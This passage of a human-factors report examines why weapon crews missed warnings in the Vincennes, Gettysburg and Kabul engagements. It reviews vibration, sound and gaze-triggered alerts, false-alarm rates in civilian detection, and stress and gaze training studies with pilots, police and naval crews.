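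By contrast, the investigators found that the Aegis system on the Vincennes had worked as designed. But the design allowed an aircraft's track number to change without warning, and the IFF range setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved.

#### Training

The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped to plan the attack on Yemen. The navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. This matters because a captain can dismiss a quiet objection more easily than an insistent one.

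The Vincennes's tapes record a small but unusually clear example of an officer failing to act on a displayed message. The officer who coordinated the ship's air defence had to authorise the missile launch from his console. The system repeatedly displayed a message to select a weapon, but he pressed "engage" four times instead and did not find the right button until three seconds after the captain had turned the key. Meanwhile, another operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times because the authorisation had not come through.

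The officer may have panicked, as this suggests, or he may not have known the sequence, since he was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. A calm drill on the same console would have helped to show which.

#### Time pressure

The Vincennes's captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, officers could also hear gunfire and were receiving reports of bullets hitting the hull, and the ship leaned 32 degrees in a sharp turn. Even a calm crew might have failed to reconcile every readout in that time.

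Time pressure explains Kabul less well. The final decision may have been rushed, but many of the assumptions behind it had been made hours earlier. Although Said thought the strike team had too little time to reach sound conclusions, Steven Kwon, head of the organisation that employed Ahmadi, asked how the military could follow an aid worker for eight hours without finding out who he was.

#### What could separate them

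Better records would settle some of these disputes. The Vincennes's tapes did not record what the captain and his chief advisers did at their consoles, so a failure to look at the displays is hardest to check for the people whose attention mattered most. Recording the audio in each person's headset would show whether a ceasefire call reached them. Interviewing crew members separately, before they hear one another's accounts or read the ship's report, would make it easier to tell mistakes made during the battle from mistakes in memory.

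Kabul is the easiest case to test, because the missed warning is on video. If the military released the footage, researchers could show it to drone operators who had never seen it. They would tell half the operators beforehand that the car probably carried a bomb, and the other half that nobody knew who was in it. Within each group, half would watch while a colleague faced the threat of an electric shock. If the briefing changed how many operators noticed the child and the threat did not, prior belief would be the better explanation. If the threat made more operators miss the child whichever briefing they had heard, that would be evidence of narrowing.

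## Touch, sound and gaze-based alerts for missed warnings

The Vincennes's officers had read-outs of the airliner's altitude in front of them, but a brighter number would have helped only someone who was looking toward it. Designers have therefore tried warnings that operators can feel or hear, and warnings that appear only when an eye tracker indicates that the operator has missed something. The volunteers who tested these alerts were often very busy, but experimenters did not deliberately threaten them, and none of them supervised an autonomous weapon.

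### Why a warning in another sense might get through

According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have partly separate mental resources for information from different senses, so a visual task competes less with a task that relies on hearing or touch than with another visual task. An officer who is following a missile on a screen should therefore take in a vibration more easily than another line of text. The officer can also feel a vibration while looking elsewhere.

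But the officer still has to work out what the vibration means and decide whether to act on it. If threat makes people drop whatever seems least important, they may feel a low-priority vibration and carry on, just as they might ignore a line of text. Auditory exclusion and the tones that Raveh and Lavie's volunteers missed also suggest that the senses are only partly separate. A threat may weaken audible warnings further, as it did in Johnson and Shapiro's experiment.

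### Vibrations on the wrist and waist

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested vibration alerts with instructor pilots in a simulator of a modern airliner. The autopilot sometimes changed its settings without a command, and the pilots had to notice each change. One group had only the usual visual indicator, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that the visual group noticed 83% of the changes and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots who felt the vibration usually responded about a second sooner, and for one kind of event they took about two seconds instead of five.

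Sarter also reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that vibration had the largest advantage when the pilots were busiest, and did not make them worse at flying or at spotting other aircraft. Vibrations on the inside and outside of the wrist signaled different kinds of change, and pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases. In a companion experiment, larger visual signals at the edge of vision also helped, but pilots still missed many of them.

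*A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) combined 45 studies and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved performance.

In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013) compared vibration with sound. Sixty US Army cadets at West Point watched three screens side by side. They looked for messages from one sender in a chat window, a particular route marker in a driver's view of a road, and new symbols on a map. In some sessions, when a target appeared, a belt vibrated in the direction of that screen, a tone came from a speaker under it, or both.

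| Cue | Time to respond (seconds) | Missed targets, compared with no cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | – |
| Vibration | 1.94 | 28% fewer |
| Tone | 2.12 | 76% fewer |
| Both | 1.93 | 86% fewer |

All the cues sped up responses by about the same amount, but the reduction in misses with vibration alone was not statistically significant. The cadets rated the work as less demanding with any cue and preferred having both. However, every cue was correct, so the cadets never had to decide whether to believe one.

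Hancock and colleagues expect such cues to help most in very stressful work, such as emergency rescue, but they did not test this. Electric shock, the usual laboratory threat, would be a poor choice for such a test. People waiting for a shock have a special reason to attend to their skin, so they might notice a vibration that a frightened officer would ignore. An audience that judges the volunteers would be a better threat.

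### A belt that points to the enemy

A vibration can also draw attention away from civilians. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, 20 students acted as the gunner of a simulated tank while controlling a robot and answering questions over a headset. On each 15-minute route, they had to shoot ten enemy soldiers and report ten civilians. In most sessions, a belt with eight vibrating points indicated the direction of each soldier but did not react to civilians.

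The belt helped the students find many more of the soldiers, and they also did better with the robot and the questions. But they reported only 28% of the civilians with cues, compared with 45% without them. The loss was greatest when the belt was the only cue and smaller when a diagram on the screen also showed the direction.

Boxes around targets cause the same problem on a video display, so moving the cue to another sense does not remove it. In *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention*, visual attention spread about twice as widely after a touch cue as after a visual one, and about four times as widely after a sound, so a person cued by touch or sound might be more likely to notice a bystander close to the target. But the civilians in the gunners' task could be anywhere around the tank, so a somewhat wider spread would not have helped much.

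### Tones and speech

Neither sound nor touch is always the better channel for an alert. Hancock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Glumm, Kehring and White in which tank gunners fired as quickly after a directional tone as after a visual cue, and more slowly after a vibration. Cues that gave no direction were the least useful. This suggests that an alarm should at least indicate which display to check.

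Multiple resource theory implies that a spoken warning will compete with other speech. Senior officers on the Vincennes already had trouble finding a chance to speak on their crowded circuit, and another voice could have made that worse. Sarter cites research by Latorella in which people were slower to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. A vibration avoids this competition but carries very little information. The two-location code on the pilots' wrists conveyed much less than a message such as "the aircraft is climbing". One option is to get the officer's attention with a vibration and put the explanation on the display.

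### Removing what the operator is staring at

All these alerts give the operator more to deal with. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried removing something instead. They argued that a person fixated on one part of a display needs help shifting attention away from it, and that another alarm does not provide this help.

Twenty-three French defence staff steered a real ground robot using its video feed. Each was trying to read a message on a target when the experimenters triggered a low-battery warning and the robot began to drive itself back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised this situation and knew they should let the robot return.

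Of the 12 participants who had only these alerts, 8 kept trying to reach the target, and all 8 said they had noticed none of the changes. For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation then took its place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for three more. All 11 noticed the problem, and 10 let the robot return. The remaining participant knew about the battery problem but thought the robot had enough power left to finish.

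| During the battery failure | Usual alerts | Video removed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the failure | 4 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Display areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The difference is very large for such a small experiment, but the participants whose video disappeared also got an explanation where they were looking. The same text over an uninterrupted video might have worked nearly as well. The best evidence that removing the video itself helped is that 9 of the 11 looked at another part of the screen within the first second, before any explanation appeared. The heart rates do not establish that stress made participants miss the alerts, because those who fought the robot for control may have been stressed by missing them.

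Dehais and colleagues consider removing information from the display a last resort because that information may be vital. They stopped the robot while its video was off, but nobody can stop a missile in flight this way. A drone crew that lost its video for even a second might lose the target or miss a child running into view. Removal is much safer before launch, when the crew can delay firing.

A gentler method dims the rest of the screen. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, compared five visual alerts. Thirty air traffic specialists guided one aircraft while watching for alerts at least 15° away, and were told to prioritize the alerts. Each kind of alert appeared 240 times. Participants missed 20 alerts in plain red text and 21 in blinking red text, although blinking text was the standard signal for a possible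 collision. They missed none when the screen dimmed around the aircraft, when circles closed in on it, or when yellow brackets pulsed around its label.

Dimming and circles made participants worse at guiding their own aircraft, but the brackets did not. Participants said that dimming forced them to stop what they were doing and that it was hard to resume. Imbert and colleagues recommend the brackets for ordinary use. They think the brackets worked better than blinking text because of their colour, larger area and jerky movement, so just making a small label flash may help very little.

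Operators also have to understand an unusual alert. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tinted the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds whenever two aircraft came too close. The 22 experienced controllers did not know about the flash beforehand. With it, they detected 69% of the collision alerts instead of 58% and responded in 6.4 seconds instead of 9.7.

Half of the controllers worked out what the flash was for, and they detected 92% of the alerts that came with it, compared with 47% for the others. Some of the others thought the screen was faulty or that the experimenters were trying to stress them. The controllers who understood may just have been more observant, so training would not necessarily bring everyone up to 92%. But explaining the flash beforehand takes almost no effort, and a crew under fire has more reason than these controllers to take a sudden red screen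 for a malfunction.

### Alerts triggered by gaze

An eye tracker lets a system alert operators only when they have not looked at something. Jei and colleagues tested this in *Eyes on the Mission*, published in January 2026. They built a simulated command centre with three 70-inch screens and a large touchscreen table. Each participant commanded a mission to protect a political convoy as it drove through hostile territory. Simulated operators used drones to search for missiles along the route, and an air-strike team destroyed the ones they found. The commander could stop the convoy, change its route or send the drones elsewhere.

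An eye tracker below the central map followed the commander's gaze. The system issued an alert only if the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone. The alert was a message under the map, a communications indicator turning red, or a flashing red box on the timeline of air strikes.

The 25 participants were students with an average age of 22, and most had some military training. Each completed one mission with the gaze-based cues and one without, and had to leave the room twice per mission to work on another task. Their score out of 100 depended on the convoy's condition (50%), the time taken (35%) and how many late air strikes they reported (15%).

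Overall, participants scored higher with the cues, but the improvement appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may need some experience before the cues help them. A simpler explanation is that practice also raised scores. Suppose practice and the cues each add 10 points. Someone who scores 50 without cues would then score 70 with them the second time. Someone who starts with cues would score 60 both times, because practice makes up for losing them. The cues could therefore help beginners too, but the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

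The cues did not significantly speed up participants' first decision after an interruption. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had cues, perhaps because the convoy lost health less often and they had less reason to check.

In interviews afterwards, participants were positive about the experiment. One said the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware", and others said a message about a lost drone had prompted them to send a replacement. Yet 88% reportedly did not notice the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest they may have influenced people unconsciously. But the interviewers asked whether anything had differed between the two missions, so some participants may have read the messages without realising they were new.

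The cues appeared only on the central screen, so a commander facing another screen could miss them. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, addressed this in June by adding a beep and a spoken message. Thirty-five students completed one mission with visual cues alone and one with sound added. Sound raised their scores by about 9 points, which only just reached statistical significance.

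In the missions with sound, participants noticed 64% of the important events before any cue appeared, compared with 46% in the missions without it. The sound cannot have directly helped them notice events that happened before it. The researchers think the occasional beeps may have kept participants more alert, but they did not measure arousal. If the beeps do work by raising alertness, they might help a highly aroused crew less, or even harm it. The system also intervened when a participant looked at an event but did not act, and it intervened just as often with sound as without, so participants noticed more events with sound but do not seem to have acted any faster.

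### When most alarms are false

The simulation in *Eyes on the Mission* always had an accurate record of every drone loss. Software that looks for civilians in real video will make mistakes, and these are more troublesome because civilians rarely appear. Suppose the software checks 1,000 video frames, 20 of which contain a civilian whose presence should stop the strike. It catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other frames.

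| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian in danger | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No civilian in danger | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (about 27%) are correct, although the software classifies 95% of all frames correctly. If it checks one frame per second, an alarm goes off about every 15 seconds. If only one frame in a thousand contains a civilian in danger, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

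Researchers separately measure two operator responses to an imperfect alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, often called the "cry wolf" effect, while events the alarm misses tend to reduce reliance. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* cites evidence that the two are not fully independent, because frequent false alarms can make people distrust the system even when it is silent.

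The same study also tested a faulty version of the gunner's belt on 24 people. For half of them, it signalled every soldier but gave many false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but missed 8 soldiers in 10. People who had rated their control of attention as good often ignored the belt that gave false alarms, and searched for themselves when they had the belt that missed soldiers. People who had rated their control as poor followed whichever belt they had, and did well with the one that gave false alarms but very badly with the one that missed soldiers. Each group had only about six people, so the pattern is tentative. If fear weakens control of attention, frightened operators might behave more like the people who rated their control as poor, and trust the alarm too much when it is silent.

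A review by Wickens and Dixon, which the gunner study also cites, found that automation that was less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. That threshold is a poor guide for civilian alarms. The gunner study measured reliability as the share of all events that the belt handled correctly. By that measure, the software in the example is 95% reliable, but nearly three in four of its alarms would be false.

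The burden of a false alarm depends on what it requires of the operator. Operators may tolerate 49 false alarms if they only have to glance at a marked spot each time, but a crew under missile attack will probably look for a way to switch the system off if each alarm blocks the weapon. An operator who checks only half of the alarms will find about 9 of the 20 civilians.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, such as one for ordinary video and one for infrared. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, about 87% of the alarms will be correct, but the system will detect only 81% of the civilians, missing nearly twice as many as before. In practice, the same smoke or roof may hide a civilian from both detectors. Sarter describes another approach, the likelihood alarm, which indicates whether a problem is possible, probable or certain. Operators could then interrupt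 what they are doing for a probable civilian and check a possible one when they have a moment.

### Recognising a civilian or noticing a gap

Some alerts work only if the system detects the problem. Others need only a record of where the operator has looked, and can prompt the operator to check a neglected part of the display even if the system has detected nothing there. *Eyes on the Mission* combined the two approaches, because its system had to detect both that something had happened and that the commander had not looked at it.

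The warnings in the three investigated engagements would have suited different alerts:

| Missed warning | Alert that recognises the problem | Prompt to look at a neglected area |
|---|---|---|
| Child on the video, Kabul | Works only if the software detects the child | Could work if the operator then notices the child |
| Airliner climbing, Vincennes | Could work, because Aegis had the altitude | Could work if the operator reads the altitude |
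| New track number, Vincennes | Could work, because Aegis made the change | Unlikely to help unless the display marks the change |
| IFF failure, Gettysburg | Works only if the system detects its own fault | Unlikely to help unless the display shows the fault |

Alerting an operator to an equipment fault or a change of altitude is easier, because the system often has that information already. Alerting them to a civilian is harder, because software has to detect the person first, and if it fails, only a prompt for the operator to look could help.

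In an earlier example, a calm operator glanced at one area about every 5 seconds and a frightened one about every 28, both at random. Suppose the system prompts them whenever they have not looked there for 10 seconds, and they always look immediately. The calm operator would get about two prompts a minute and the frightened one about five. The frightened operator's chance of looking within 10 seconds of a civilian appearing there would rise from 30% to 100%.

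Real operators would not always follow the prompts. Most prompts would direct them to an empty street, and they would be interrupted more often when several areas were neglected. The system would also count a glance as a check even if the operator took nothing in. The system could require the operator to confirm that the area is clear, but a hurried operator may learn to press the button without looking properly.

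The eye tracker may also fail when the operator needs it most. Jei and colleagues could not calibrate theirs properly for two of their 25 participants, who were students and not under threat. If a frightened operator leans towards the screen and the tracker loses track of their eyes, the prompts may stop, and the operator could assume they have checked everything. The display should therefore make it obvious when the system is no longer tracking the operator's gaze.

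## Training people to keep attending widely under stress

Training could help frightened operators keep checking their displays without waiting for an alert. Most of the evidence comes from novice pilots, athletes and police officers, and it mainly concerns how well they do a task they already know about, not what else they notice while doing it.

### Stress exposure training

Stress exposure training prepares people for stressful work by having them practise it under stress. It grew out of stress inoculation training, a therapy that taught people to cope with phobias, pain and anger. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, divide it into three phases.

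In the first phase, trainees learn how stress is likely to feel, what will happen around them and what they can do about it. Instructors might tell a warship's crew that a pounding heart is normal, that they may stop checking altitudes and that several people will talk at once. In one experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, people given this kind of information before a stressful decision task were less anxious and made fewer errors than those given only general instructions.

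In the second phase, trainees practise skills that should withstand stress. They may learn to control their breathing, replace worries with thoughts about the task, or decide which task comes first. They may also overlearn a procedure by practising it well after they can do it correctly. Soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. But overlearning can make people rigid, so they may repeat a drilled response when it is no longer correct.

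In the third phase, trainees use these skills in a simulation that gradually becomes more stressful. Practising in calm conditions may not be enough. In a 1984 experiment by Zakay and Wooler, ordinary training improved people's decisions when they had plenty of time but not under time pressure. Driskell and Johnston advise against starting with intense stress, because it can interfere with learning and because trainees who keep failing lose confidence.

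Stress training does not necessarily widen attention. One skill that Driskell and Johnston recommend is concentrating on relevant information and returning to it after a distraction. This helps an operator who is distracted by noise or worry, but it could teach an operator who considers civilians irrelevant to ignore them more effectively.

### The navy's programme

The US Office of Naval Research set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the Vincennes shootdown and the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark. According to Johnston and Paris, its goal was to find principles of training and human performance that would reduce decision errors. The Vincennes had fired at a harmless aircraft and the Stark had failed to stop an attack, so simply teaching crews to hesitate would have made errors like the Stark's more likely.

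Johnston and Paris report that the programme tested stress exposure training, team leader training and critical thinking training, and that all three improved performance. Driskell and Johnston describe three phases of stress exposure training for a combat information centre. The first covers stressors such as noise and time pressure, the second includes practice in making decisions and doing several tasks at once, and the third combines these in a simulation. The tasks have to be practised together, because people who have practised two tasks separately do not seem to get better at combining them.

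Driskell and Johnston also report an experiment, run with their colleague Eduardo Salas, that complicates the aim of keeping attention wide. They trained some people to search for information systematically and compare all the options, and others to consider few options, search in no fixed order and decide quickly. The second group performed better on a task with time pressure and ambiguous data. A thorough search can therefore take more time than a crew has, but the quicker method is safe only if the few things people check include the information that should stop them from acting.

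### Less anxiety, and somewhat better performance

In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They expressed the benefit of training as a correlation, where 0 means no benefit.

| Outcome | Number of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about a particular task, such as an exam | 19 | 0.51 |
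| State anxiety | 40 | 0.37 |
| Performance under stress | 11 | 0.30 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 73% of trained people would outperform the average untrained person. This is a useful improvement, but the estimate comes from only 11 tests, only one of them outside a laboratory. Many of the studies concerned exams, public speaking or teaching. Extra sessions further reduced anxiety but did not further improve performance, so a crew that feels calmer after a long course may not be any better at its job.

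How people practised mattered more. For performance, the correlation was 0.48 when trainees acted out the skills and 0.16 when they only imagined using them. Saunders and colleagues could not test whether stress should increase gradually, because too few studies had done this, so the original evidence for this central feature of the third phase was thin.

A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covered fields including sport and law enforcement. With an outlier removed, people who had practised under pressure scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than people who had not. Both novices and experienced performers benefited.

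### Transfer to new stressors

No simulator can reproduce a real missile attack, so the training is useful only if its benefits carry over to stress that people have not practised with. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested this in the laboratory. Some people trained with noise and then worked under time pressure, or the reverse, while others switched to a new task. The benefits remained in each case. However, noise and deadlines are much milder than the prospect of being killed or of killing someone by mistake.

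McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested whether stress training in a simulator transfers to a real aircraft. They taught 30 people with no flying experience to make turns in a simulator. Half then kept one foot in 9°C water for fifteen minutes. The experimenters told them how to cope during the first five minutes, and they flew the simulator for the other ten. The others spent the same time rehearsing and flying without the cold water or the advice.

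Both groups then took the controls of a light aircraft and made ten turns in 15 minutes. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly. Flight instructors who did not know which training each person had received also rated this group higher.

This is good evidence that stress training can help with a real task, but it cannot show whether the trainees noticed more, because they wore blinders that hid the view outside and every instrument except one display. The experimenters had also told the stress-trained group to ignore distractions and pay close attention to the heading and bank angle. That advice suits a pilot who needs only those figures, but a supervisor on a warship who followed it might watch one missile closely and miss the airliner.

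The closest result to watching a screen comes from sport. In *The effects of high- and low-anxiety training on the anticipation judgements*, elite athletes trained to predict opponents' actions from video, either while anxious or in calmer conditions. Both groups improved, but in a later test that made them anxious, only those who had trained while anxious remained accurate; the others became less accurate. These athletes knew the information they needed was in the opponent's movements, whereas a supervisor may not know where a warning will appear.

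### Police officers who practise under fire

Dutch researchers have tested this kind of practice on police officers, using opponents who shoot back with soap cartridges. *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers*, a pilot study of seven officers, found that they shot less accurately, blinked more often and made themselves smaller to avoid being hit when the opponent returned fire. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that their eyes were closed for 2.6% of the time instead of 0.7%. Officers under threat may therefore lose sight of a scene for a small part of the time because they close their eyes.

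*Facing the fear* describes an earlier experiment in which 17 officers had three one-hour shooting practice sessions. Some practised against an opponent who fired back, and the rest shot at cardboard targets. Afterwards, return fire no longer made the first group less accurate, but it reduced the second group's accuracy as much as before.

*Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011) found the same pattern among 27 officers, and the benefit was still present four months later. It suggested that the benefit might come from changes in how officers directed their gaze towards task-relevant information. The lasting benefit is encouraging for military crews, who may go months between a course and an attack. However, the study measured success by how often officers hit an opponent they already knew about.

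Officers who shoot better may not make better decisions about whom to shoot. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, 36 officers faced suspects on video who either fired a gun or surrendered. In the threatening condition, a device could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. Li and Cui report that mistaken shots at surrendering suspects rose from about 12% to 18% under this threat. These shots came after about 380 milliseconds, compared with 460 for correct ones. Threat did not change where the officers looked, so they seem to have fired because they expected a gun, before taking in what they saw.

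Training did not remove this tendency. Li and Cui describe a follow-up in which researchers randomly assigned 57 officers to one of three kinds of practice or to a control group. Threat raised mistaken shots from about 10% to 17% before the training, and raised them again afterwards. A supervisor who expects an attack might similarly approve a strike before taking in the evidence against it. If so, supervisors would have to practise cases in which the expected attacker turns out to be harmless, as well as learning to look in the right place.

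### Where elite officers look

In 2012 Vickers and Lewinski compared 11 elite officers with 13 novices as each faced a person who drew either a gun or a phone. Li and Cui summarise the results:

| Measure | Elite officers | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Fired at the person with the phone | 18% | 62% |
| Length of the final steady look before acting (ms) | 318 | 265 |

Over the elite officers' last six looks, the share directed at the object in the person's hand rose from 18% to 71%. In 84% of trials, the novices shifted their gaze to their own weapon just before firing, so they had less chance to see what the person was holding. In this case, a steadier gaze on the possible threat could protect an innocent person, because officers looking at the object could see that it was a phone. The elite officers also differed from the novices in age and experience, so the comparison does not prove that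 their gaze caused their better decisions.

Elite officers sometimes look at the weapon for less time than ordinary officers do. In a Dutch comparison of 59 officers, members of an arrest team looked at the suspect's gun for about 320 milliseconds at a time, compared with 480 for ordinary officers, and spent longer aiming. The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Officers who have to identify an object need to study it, but once they know it is a gun, more looking adds little. Experts in both studies seem to have looked at whatever the task required next.

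In the German study *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) gave 25 cadets 90 minutes of training in where to look and how to stay aware of a situation, while another 35 cadets practised precision and speed. Correct decisions increased between the first test and the last.

Two later randomised trials used a similar video-based approach. *When failure is not an option* tested it on 45 experienced officers, and *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) repeated it with 52 cadets. The trained cadets responded faster and hit the target sooner. None of the cadets shot an unarmed person even before the training, so the trial could not show whether the training would prevent such mistakes.

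Virtual reality makes it easier to repeat a scenario and record gaze throughout. Li and Cui describe an American trial in which 43 people completed 20 minutes of visual training and 44 served as controls. The researchers used an eye tracker built into the headset to measure how soon participants first looked at a target. Li and Cui, whose search ran to January 2026, conclude from the training studies as a whole that gaze becomes more efficient and responses faster, but that experienced officers' decisions hardly improve.

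### The possible cost to bystanders

Efficient gaze usually means looking sooner and longer at the likely threat, which leaves less time for everything else. In *Experience-Dependent Effects to Situational Awareness in Police Officers*, officers and trainees viewed photographs of staged police encounters. The experts looked at suspects' hands earlier than the trainees did. They also spent less time on the surroundings, where a bystander might be, averaging 1.5 seconds compared with 2.0 for the least experienced trainees. The study did not measure what people missed, however, and an expert may take in more from a shorter look.

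A German comparison of 37 officers points to a similar trade-off. Tactical officers looked at suspects' hands and hips for about 18 seconds in total, compared with 12 and 10 seconds for two groups of patrol officers. They looked at faces for less than 3 seconds, compared with about 8 for the patrol officers. Faces attract attention easily, so the tactical officers had apparently learned to resist a conspicuous but less useful part of the scene. If training can do that, it might also teach a drone operator to look away from a marked lorry and check the street. However, the operator would have to practise finding people in the street as well as confirming the lorry.

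The way researchers score a scenario can hide the risk of attending too narrowly. In an American study of 44 officers who faced an armed attacker, those classed as efficient scanners looked longer at threats and possible threats, and less at a truck that the researchers considered irrelevant. They returned fire 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Under this scoring, ignoring the truck counted as good performance, although on a real street someone might be sheltering behind it.

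These trials measured anxiety, smooth flying, shooting, speed, gaze and decisions about a visible suspect. None measured whether people supervising a weapon noticed more peripheral warnings, in either sense of "peripheral". A trial could measure this by adding a few unexpected civilians or contradictory altitudes to the final test and counting how many the trainees reported. It would also need to count wrongly aborted engagements, because a crew could avoid striking civilians by aborting every engagement, which would leave its ship undefended.

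### Training attention away from threat

Attention bias training uses a computer task to change how strongly threats attract people's attention. The usual version adapts the dot-probe test from the rocket study so that the target always replaces the neutral item, and people learn to look away from the threat. Another version has the target replace the threatening and neutral items equally often, to teach people to balance their attention. Alon, Azriel and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial of supervised remotely-delivered attention bias modification*, tested both versions on people with post-traumatic stress disorder. They expected the balanced version to work better, as it had in clinics.

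For soldiers who have the disorder, the aim would be to relieve their symptoms, but a crew under attack has to watch the missile and still be able to look elsewhere. The balanced version is therefore closer to what the crew needs. Training crews to look away from threats could be dangerous.

Even as a treatment for PTSD, threat-related training has had little effect on symptoms in the few trials conducted, according to *Threat Sensitivity, Stress, and Alcohol Use in Probable PTSD* (May 2026). There is also little evidence that the training changes attention.

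A 2025 replication by Pond and colleagues tested a related treatment for severe worry. In the original experiment, only 23 participants completed five sessions of either the training or a placebo. Meyer (2024) explains in *Examining attentional retraining of threat as an intervention in pathological worry* that Pond's group planned to repeat it with up to 200 people and registered the methods before collecting data. FORRT's replication database entry, *Attentional retraining*, records evidence of no effect on every measure except depression, for which the result was inconclusive.

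This makes it less likely that a few sessions of the same task would help a weapon crew, but it doesn't settle the question. The participants were chronic worriers, and the training used pairs of words to reduce worry and anxiety, not to help anyone notice a civilian while under threat. Rehearsing an engagement under threat is also very different from this training, and the police experiments suggest it can protect at least some skills.

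### Scan routines and crew roles

A scan routine is a fixed order for checking a display, such as the video, the map, the altitude and then the edges of the frame. It could help under threat because people waiting for a shock tend to be worse at keeping a goal in mind, and an overlearned routine would reduce the need to remember what to check next. It could also help operators catch rare signals, because they would check for them even when they didn't expect any. But operators can still look at a signal without noticing it, and they may follow the usual order when the situation calls for a different one.

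Trainers could check what trainees notice by occasionally placing something at each point in the routine and asking them to report it. They should also have some trainees practise without a routine, because extra practice alone might help. The police and pilot experiments did not include this comparison.

Assigning someone to look for civilians would make that search a high priority for at least one member of the crew. Adding people does not help if they all attend to the same problem. In 1972, the whole crew of an American airliner became preoccupied with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. For four minutes nobody properly monitored the flight, and the aircraft flew into the ground. In a drone crew, the sensor operator has to keep the camera on the target, so someone else should probably look for civilians.

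Assigning someone a monitoring role can also fail. In 1978 another airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. According to the accident report, the first officer was supposed to monitor the captain, and the flight engineer was supposed to monitor them both, but neither did.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people keep working as a team under stress. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which teams of three made decisions under normal or stressful conditions. Under stress, people thought less about the team and more about their own part of the task, and teams that lost this shared view performed worse. In a second experiment, some teams learned how stress affects teamwork and practised giving one another feedback in a simulation. They kept a broader view of the team's work and performed better under stress than untrained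 teams. However, thinking about the team does not necessarily mean noticing more on a display, and nobody in these teams was assigned to look for civilians.

More recent military work has also focused on teams. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) examined US Army soldiers' reactions to stress, attitudes to their squads and learning during a three-day course.

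An invented example shows why a crew would need to practise speaking up as well as looking. Suppose a designated watcher notices 80% of civilians, reports 90% of those, and persuades the person controlling the weapon to stop in 80% of the reported cases. The watcher then prevents 58% of the strikes on civilians (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). If practice raises both reporting and persuasion to 95% while noticing stays at 80%, the watcher prevents 72%.

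An objection failed to stop the Vincennes's captain, which suggests that the later steps matter. A crew could agree on a short phrase that requires the person at the controls to pause and check the conflicting information if there is time. The crew would have to rehearse this under threat, with some objections that turn out to be wrong, so that the captain learns to check an objection without automatically obeying it.
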